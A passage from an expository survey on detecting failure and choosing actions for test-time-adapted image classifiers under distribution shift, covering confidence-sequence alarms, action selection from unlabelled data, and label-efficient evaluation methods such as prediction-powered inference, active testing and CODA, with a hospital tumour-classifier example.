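U is an upper bound on the source error, L_t is a lower bound on the average target error over the first t batches, and ε is the increase in error the hospital will tolerate. If U is 11% and ε is 5 points, the alarm goes off when L_t passes 16%.

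Repeating an ordinary significance test after every batch will eventually produce a false alarm. Schirmer and colleagues avoid this with a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a chosen probability. They allowed a 17.5% chance that L_t would ever be too high and a 2.5% chance that U would be too low, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm was at most 20%.

Calculating L_t would normally take target labels. In place of the missing loss, the method uses the model's uncertainty, which is one minus its highest class probability, and counts predictions above a threshold as uncertain. For classification error, the bound is

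average target error ≥ share of target predictions that are uncertain − share of source predictions that are uncertain but right.

If 30% of target predictions are uncertain and 8% of source predictions were uncertain but right, the target error is at least 22%, before allowing for sampling noise.

The guarantee depends on an assumption about the errors in this substitution. Averaged over time, the share of target predictions that are uncertain but correct must not exceed the corresponding share of source predictions plus the share of target predictions that are confident but wrong. Checking this requires target labels. A new stain could violate the assumption by making the classifier uncertain about patches it still classifies correctly, which might cause a false alarm.

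Overconfidence can instead cause the method to miss failures. If adaptation makes the model confident in its errors, the assumption is easier to satisfy, but fewer predictions count as uncertain and L_t falls. The guarantee limits only false alarms, not missed failures. To reduce the risk of missing failures, the method chooses a new threshold after each update. It runs the adapted model on 1,000 labelled source examples and picks the threshold that best separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

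The alarm stayed silent on unshifted ImageNet images and on satellite images, where the model's error rose slowly but stayed within the limit. Under severe noise, it went off within 25 batches for every adaptation method tested. Schirmer and colleagues also made Tent collapse by setting its learning rate very high, and the alarm detected the rise in error soon afterwards. The new thresholds probably explain this, because a collapsed model also gets most source examples wrong, so at the best threshold nearly all its predictions count as uncertain. The alarm would not go off for a model that stayed accurate on the source while confidently failing on the target, as in the earlier swapped-classes example.

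The alarm failed for methods that adapt only the last layer, because their uncertainty hardly varied between examples. Replacing uncertainty with the distance to the nearest class prototype gave better bounds. The alarm can also be slow, because the test uses the average error since deployment. If a classifier has a 10% error rate for 1,000 batches and then jumps to 50%, its average error takes another 177 batches to pass 16%, even if every label is available.

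### When the data cannot show which action is best

After an alarm, the hospital still has to choose an action, such as keeping the source-only model, re-estimating the normalisation statistics or running Tent. In September 2026, Jhawar and Wang asked when unlabelled data can determine the best of these actions. Their pair of targets with identical inputs, mentioned earlier, shows how the data can fail to do so. The inputs are of three kinds, and the targets differ only in how often each kind belongs to class 1.

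| Input | Share of both targets | Source-only prediction | Adapted prediction | Class 1 in target A | Class 1 in target B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 45% | 1 | 0 | 25% | 75% |
| x₂ | 25% | 0 | 1 | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| x₃ | 30% | 0 | 0 | 18.75% | 6.25% |

In target A, the source-only model has an error of 0.5625 and the adapted model 0.2500. In target B, the errors are 0.2100 and 0.5275. If the two targets are equally likely, any rule for choosing between the models picks the wrong one at least half the time. Each wrong choice adds at least 0.3125 to the error, so the rule adds at least 0.156 on average.

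Knowing which action is best is easier than knowing each action's error. If the data had left two possibilities, that adaptation cut the error from 56% to 25% or that it cut the error from 40% to 30%, the hospital would know to adapt without knowing the resulting error. Jhawar and Wang prove that the data determine a best action exactly when the same action is best for every target consistent with the data.

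They also studied how much data adaptation needs. In their model, two equally common classes form bell curves centred at −μ and μ with standard deviation σ, and the classifier separates them at zero. The target moves both curves by δ. The hospital can keep the boundary at zero or move it to the average of n unlabelled target examples. Keeping it causes more errors as δ grows, while moving it removes the shift but adds noise from estimating the average. The two options have equal error when δ is about

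√(μ² + σ²) / √n.

With μ = 2, σ = 1 and n = 100, the break-even shift is 0.22. For smaller shifts, doing nothing is better. A batch of 25 would double the break-even shift to 0.45. At δ = 1, moving the boundary reduces the error from 8.0% to about 2.5%.

Shifts that produce the same average can also require opposite corrections. With μ = 2, a target average of 1 could mean that both curves moved by 1, or that neither moved and 75% of examples now belong to the upper class. In the second case, moving the boundary to 1 raises the error from 2.3% to 11.9%, because the best boundary shifts slightly in the other direction, towards the rarer class. A hospital that re-centred its features could make this mistake if it attributed an increase in tumours to a new stain. The two cases have different full distributions, so a more detailed summary than the average could distinguish them.

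Jhawar and Wang then showed that the best action can depend on the order of the images. They compared five actions, including Tent and keeping the source-only model, on pairs of streams that contained the same images in different orders. Grouping related images instead of shuffling them changed the best action in 157 of 270 pairs from CIFAR-100-C and in 33 of 36 pairs from DomainNet-126, a smaller version of DomainNet. Average confidence, entropy and nuclear norm, computed from the source-only model over all the images, are the same for both orders, so a selector that relies only on them would choose the same action for both.

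Each selector was trained on streams where labels revealed the best action, then tested on held-out corruptions or domain transfers. The table shows how many percentage points of error each selector added compared with choosing the best action.

| Evidence used | CIFAR-100-C | DomainNet-126 |
|---|---|---|
| None, always keep the source-only model | 4.98 | 1.93 |
| Entropy (a published selector, MORPHEUS) | 4.14 | 4.89 |
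| Detailed statistics that ignore order | 1.25 | 1.93 |
| Statistics that keep the order | 0.31 | 0.03 |

On DomainNet-126, 11 numbers were enough to reach 0.03. They measured how the source-only model's confidence, entropy, predicted classes and similar outputs changed from one group of images to the next.

This advantage disappeared when the researchers randomised how images arrived. The order-based selector then added 0.34 points of error, compared with 0.21 for a version of MORPHEUS that measures the arrangement of the features. Order helps only when it affects which action is best, and the researchers designed the main experiments so that it did. A hospital would also need labelled streams resembling its own to train such a selector.

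### Choosing an action for each batch

A few target labels might settle the choice when unlabelled data can't. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) presents PORTAL, a method that chooses an action separately for each batch. PORTAL first records every available model's predictions, so one label tests them all. It requests labels only where models disagree, because a label can't separate models that agree. It stops when the remaining labels could not change the choice, or when the possible gain is too small to justify another label.

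PORTAL was tested on PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, with a model that re-estimated its normalisation statistics and averaged its predictions for each image and its mirror image. This adaptation worked well when the classes arrived mixed together. When they arrived one at a time, the adapted model's accuracy fell to 22.58%, compared with 50.88% for the unchanged model. PORTAL reached 51.28%, so it avoided this loss but barely improved on the unchanged model.

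Another PACS experiment used a simpler selection rule, which deployed a change to the model only when the changed model made fewer errors than the current one on up to three labelled images per batch. This rule raised accuracy by 2.3 points, whereas deploying the change on every batch lowered it by 5.8 points.

These choices depend on the labelled images being representative. Suppose one model is 3 points more accurate, but the way staff pick patches for labelling makes it look 2 points worse. If the per-patch difference in correctness between the models has a standard deviation of 50 points, then by Zhang and colleagues' formula, the hospital would choose the worse model 66% of the time with 100 labels and 98% of the time with 2,500.

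## How much would a few target labels add?

Several label-free checks give a perfect score to an aligned classifier that swaps tumour and normal on every target patch. Labels for three random patches would expose it, because a classifier with 85% accuracy would get all three wrong only about once in 300 tries. Less extreme failures take more labels to find, but often not many more.

### What a random sample buys

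If a pathologist labels n random target patches and the classifier classifies a fraction a of them correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n). For a classifier that is 80% accurate, the margins in percentage points are as follows.

| Labels | 95% margin | Average error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.8 | 3.2 |
| 400 | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

The calculation assumes random sampling and correct labels, but nothing about the shift or how the model was adapted. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) gives the general result that, for any distribution, a number of fresh labels proportional to ln(1/δ)/α² is enough to estimate a model's performance to within α, with failure probability δ. Halving the margin α therefore takes four times as many labels.

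The last column can be compared with the errors of label-free estimates. In Penso and Goldberger's tests on domain-adversarial models, thresholded confidence was off by 3.4 to 5.1 points on average. For a classifier near 80% accuracy, 40 to 90 random labels would do as well. On the hardest of Garg and colleagues' unseen subpopulations, the same method was off by 18 points, about the error expected from five labels. A hospital can't reliably tell from unlabelled data which of these situations it is in, but it can calculate a margin of error from a random labelled sample.

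The patches must be a random sample, and the model tends to get patches from the same slide right or wrong together. If the pathologist labels ten patches from each of ten slides, and correctness has a within-slide correlation of 0.1, the 100 labels are only as informative as 53 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to 10.8 points. Spreading the labels over more slides avoids most of this loss.

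### Labelling only the disagreements

Deciding whether adaptation helped takes fewer labels. As with PORTAL, the hospital needs to label only the patches where the adapted and source-only models disagree, and it can find those without labels.

Suppose the models sort patches into several tissue types and disagree on 10% of a large target set. A pathologist labels 100 random disagreements. The adapted model is right on 60, the source-only model on 30, and neither on the other ten. The adapted model leads by 30 points on the disagreements, so it is 3 points more accurate overall, with a margin of

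0.10 × 1.96 × √((0.90 − 0.30²) / 100) = 1.8 points.

If the pathologist had drawn the 100 patches from the whole target set, only about ten would have been disagreements, and the margin would have been about 5.9 points. Reducing the margin to 1.8 points that way would take about 1,100 labels.

With only two classes, exactly one model is right at each disagreement. A 65-to-35 split would then give the same 3-point gain, with a margin of 1.9 points. If that split holds in general, about 85 labels give an 80% chance of showing that the adapted model is better, whether the models disagree on 10% of patches or on 1%.

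The comparison doesn't show whether either model is good enough to use. It can also fail to identify the better model when confidence matters. For example, a hospital might let the classifier decide the patches it is most confident about and send the rest to a pathologist. Two models with identical predictions can then differ in value if one is less confident about its errors. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) reports 108 comparisons on nine datasets. Labeling the examples where the models disagreed always settled which was more accurate, but never which scored better for this selective use. Settling the second question took labels for 56% to 57% of the examples on average, even when those examples were chosen with hindsight.

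### Correcting the unlabelled predictions

A small labelled sample can also correct a label-free estimate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a general method for this. Applied to accuracy, it is

estimated accuracy = mean of f over all target patches + mean of (c − f) over the labelled patches,

where c is 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if not, and f is any guess at the probability that it is right, such as its confidence. Suppose entropy minimisation has pushed average confidence on the target up to 95%. On 100 labelled patches, confidence also averages 95%, but the classifier gets only 80 right. The correction is −15 points and the estimate is 80%. Adaptation inflated the confidence in both terms, so the inflation cancels. The estimate is unbiased even if f is useless, provided that f was fixed without using these labels.

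The estimate is more precise when f predicts c well. Chen, Guo and Li (2026) show in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* that, with plenty of unlabelled data, the number of labels needed falls by a fraction of about R², the share of the variation in c that f accounts for, so an R² of 0.5 halves it. Using the classifier's confidence as f may give a lower R². If the classifier is right on 95% of the half of examples it is more confident about and 65% of the other half, R² is only 0.14, and the margin of error with 100 labels falls from 7.8 points to 7.3.

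*PPI++* (2023) points out that a poor f can make the original method worse than using the labels alone. Suppose f records whether a reference model agrees with the classifier. If they agree on 80% of patches, and agreement has a correlation of only 0.25 with the classifier being right, the original method would need 50% more labels than plain sampling. *PPI++* scales f by a weight estimated from the data, and would instead need about 6% fewer labels than plain sampling. With very few labels, the usual confidence intervals become unreliable, and *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) suggests intervals based on resampling the data instead.

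Simpler designs can do equally well. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simple human sample organised by the automatic scores and adding corrections only if they improve the result enough to be worthwhile. In the example with two halves, labelling 50 random patches from each half also gives a margin of 7.3 points, without any correction.

When the hospital has several classifiers, their joint predictions contain more information. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) fits a mixture model in which each component describes the scores that all the classifiers give to one true class. The unlabelled examples mostly determine the shape of the components, and the labels help identify which class each one represents, which Steinhardt and Liang's method could not do from unlabelled data. With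 20 labels and 1,000 unlabelled examples, the accuracy estimates were off by 1.5 points on average, compared with 3.4 for the closest competitor. The advantage over using labels alone shrank from 5.6 times at 20 labels to 1.6 times at 100. Unlike prediction-powered inference, the method depends on the mixture model being roughly right. If a hospital's classifiers all grouped patches by stain, the components might represent stains instead of classes.

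### Choosing which patches to label

Active testing labels more examples where errors are likely. Suppose a classifier gets half of its 200 least confident patches wrong and 5% of the other 800, so its error is 14%. If half of the labels go to each group, the raw error rate among the labelled patches is 27.5%, about twice the true rate. Weighting the first group by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and the second by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 brings the estimate back to 14%. This takes about a third fewer labels than plain sampling needs for the same precision.

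Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, use a second model, the surrogate, to predict the loss on each example, and choose examples with probability proportional to that prediction. They needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on two simpler image datasets, and about half as many on CIFAR-100. But when they used the classifier's own entropy to choose examples, the estimates of one network's loss were worse than with random sampling, because this method rarely picks confident errors and gives them huge weights when it does. Entropy minimisation produces such errors, so test examples should not be chosen using the adapted model's own predictions.

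A separate surrogate doesn't guarantee a gain either. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026), Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues found that random sampling beat standard active testing on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses badly. Adding a prediction-powered correction generally fixed this, and their method gives confidence intervals. Their test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the results don't show how well the method works under a shift.

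### Choosing among many adapted models

With many candidates, chance plays a larger part. In the earlier example of 100 candidates averaging 70% accuracy with a standard deviation of 5 points, scoring them all on 28 random labels is about as good as using a validator with a correlation of 0.5. With 100 labels, the correlation rises to 0.74 and the chosen model is about 9 points better than average. These figures treat each model's sampling error as independent. Because the models are scored on the same labelled patches, some of the error cancels when they are compared, so the real choice should be better. But the winner's score is still partly luck, and with 100 labels it would overstate the model's accuracy by almost 8 points, so the hospital needs a fresh labelled sample to measure that accuracy.

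Papers disagree about whether a few target labels are enough to choose a good model. *ADATIME* (2022), a benchmark for time-series adaptation, chose models using five labelled target examples per class. On balanced datasets, the results were close to those from selection with all the target labels. *Tune it the Right Way* (2021), which introduced soft neighbourhood density, reported that monitoring accuracy on a few labelled samples may not find a good model.

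Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, choose the labels specifically to separate the candidates. Their method, CODA, works as follows:

1. Add up all the candidates' predictions to get a consensus label for each example.
2. Compare each candidate with the consensus to form an initial belief about how often it confuses each pair of classes.
3. From these beliefs, compute the probability that each candidate is the most accurate.
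4. Request the label that should reduce the uncertainty about the best candidate the most.
5. Update the beliefs and repeat from step 3.

The tests covered 26 tasks and more than 3,500 models. The method had the smallest total shortfall over the first 100 labels on 18 tasks. It found a model within one point of the best with fewer than 25 labels on more than half of the tasks, and with fewer than 100 labels on more than 80% of them.

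Twelve of the tasks were DomainNet transfers, each with 200 candidate models from ten adaptation methods. The table shows how many accuracy points the chosen model fell below the best candidate. The second column is the average over the twelve transfers.

| Basis of selection | Real to sketch | Twelve transfers | Wildlife cameras | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | 0.5 | 2.4 | 9.8 | 4.3 |
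| Deep Embedded Validation | 4.6 | 17.5 | – | – |
| Entropy | 3.1 | 4.4 | – | – |
| EnsV | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 13.1 |
| CODA's initial beliefs, no labels | 1.0 | 1.1 | 6.1 | 11.3 |
| 50 random labels | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| CODA, 50 labels | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| CODA, 100 labels | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

On the twelve transfers, selecting a model with 50 random labels worked no better than using EnsV, which needs none. Labels helped much more where a label-free rule failed. On Camelyon17, EnsV chose a model 13.1 points below the best, perhaps because many candidates shared the same errors, while 50 random labels cut the shortfall to 0.5 points. CODA, which chooses more carefully which examples to label, did no better than random labelling there. The Camelyon17 and wildlife-camera candidates came from methods that train for general robustness without adapting to the target, so the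 comparison may differ for adapted tumour classifiers.

CODA can also fail badly. On CoLA, a dataset for judging whether sentences are grammatical, the model it chose was 0.4 points below the best after 50 labels and 56 points below after 100. CODA had switched to a model that always gives the same answer, because it overestimated how balanced the classes were. A hospital with few tumour patches could have the same problem, and labelling a random sample would be an easy safeguard.

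You et al. object that anyone with target labels might do better to train on them. Training on them may well produce a better model, but the hospital would still need other target labels to check whether it is better.

### How many labels each class needs

Average accuracy can hide failure on a rare class. To guard against this, the classifier can return a set of plausible labels, which must contain the true label at least 90% of the time for every class. In tumour detection, a patch whose set contains both labels would go to a pathologist. The classifier gives each label a score that is low when the label fits, and the set includes every label whose score is below that class's threshold. The right threshold for tumour is the value that 90% of the target's tumour patches score below on the tumour label.

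Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that source labels and unlimited unlabelled target data can't determine these thresholds in general. For example, a target might have two groups of patches, one that resembles familiar tumour and one that doesn't. Tumour might occur only in the first group, or in both. The unlabelled patches are the same in either case, but the second case needs a higher threshold. A rule that is safe in both cases must add "tumour" to the prediction sets of patches that don't need it in the first case. As with the identifiability theorem for accuracy, an assumption such as label shift can remove the ambiguity.

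Their remedy is to label m target examples of each class and set each threshold at one of the highest scores observed. To guarantee 90% coverage for all K classes at once with confidence 1 − δ, a finite threshold requires

0.9^m ≤ δ / (2K).

With 60 classes and 95% confidence, m is 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total. With two classes, m is 42. If 10% of patches are tumour, finding 42 tumour patches in a random sample would take about 420 labels on average. If a class has fewer than m labels, the method includes it in every set, which is safe but uninformative.

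These are minimum numbers, and the first finite thresholds are very conservative. In a 60-class test on recognising people's actions, 79 labels per class gave prediction sets 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary calibration on the same labels, and 149 labels per class gave sets 2.3 times as large. Estimating every threshold to within ε takes a number of labels proportional to K log K / ε², and Han and colleagues prove that no method using fixed numbers of labels per class can improve on that rate.

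Thresholds set using source labels sometimes helped, but not predictably. When the action classifier moved to a dataset recorded with different sensors, its prediction sets contained the true label only 49% of the time, and almost never for the worst class.

### When labels are slow, unreliable or unavailable

Some labels arrive too late to prevent harm. A lender may wait months to learn whether a borrower defaults, and a model that adapts in use will have changed by then. The lender can store a random sample of inputs and run the current model on them once the outcomes are known. This tests the current model on earlier borrowers, so it can miss a recent shift in the population.

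Unreliable labels bias the result, but the bias is manageable if the errors are random. If a pathologist mislabels 5% of patches regardless of what the classifier predicts, an 80% accurate tumour classifier will appear to be 77% accurate. When two models are compared on the patches where they disagree, a true split of 65 to 35 will look like 63.5 to 36.5, so the better model still leads. Labelling errors that match the classifier's own mistakes are worse. A pathologist who sees the classifier's prediction first may accept some of those mistakes, so the hospital should hide the predictions during labelling.

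*ADATIME* suggests using source loss or Deep Embedded Validation to choose a model when there are no target labels, and found Deep Embedded Validation better on unbalanced datasets. But Deep Embedded Validation fell 17.5 points short on average in Kay and colleagues' image transfers, which makes it hard to recommend in general. The hospital can still rehearse the whole procedure on a source hospital with its labels hidden, and use the share of changed predictions to set an upper limit on how much adaptation can have changed accuracy.
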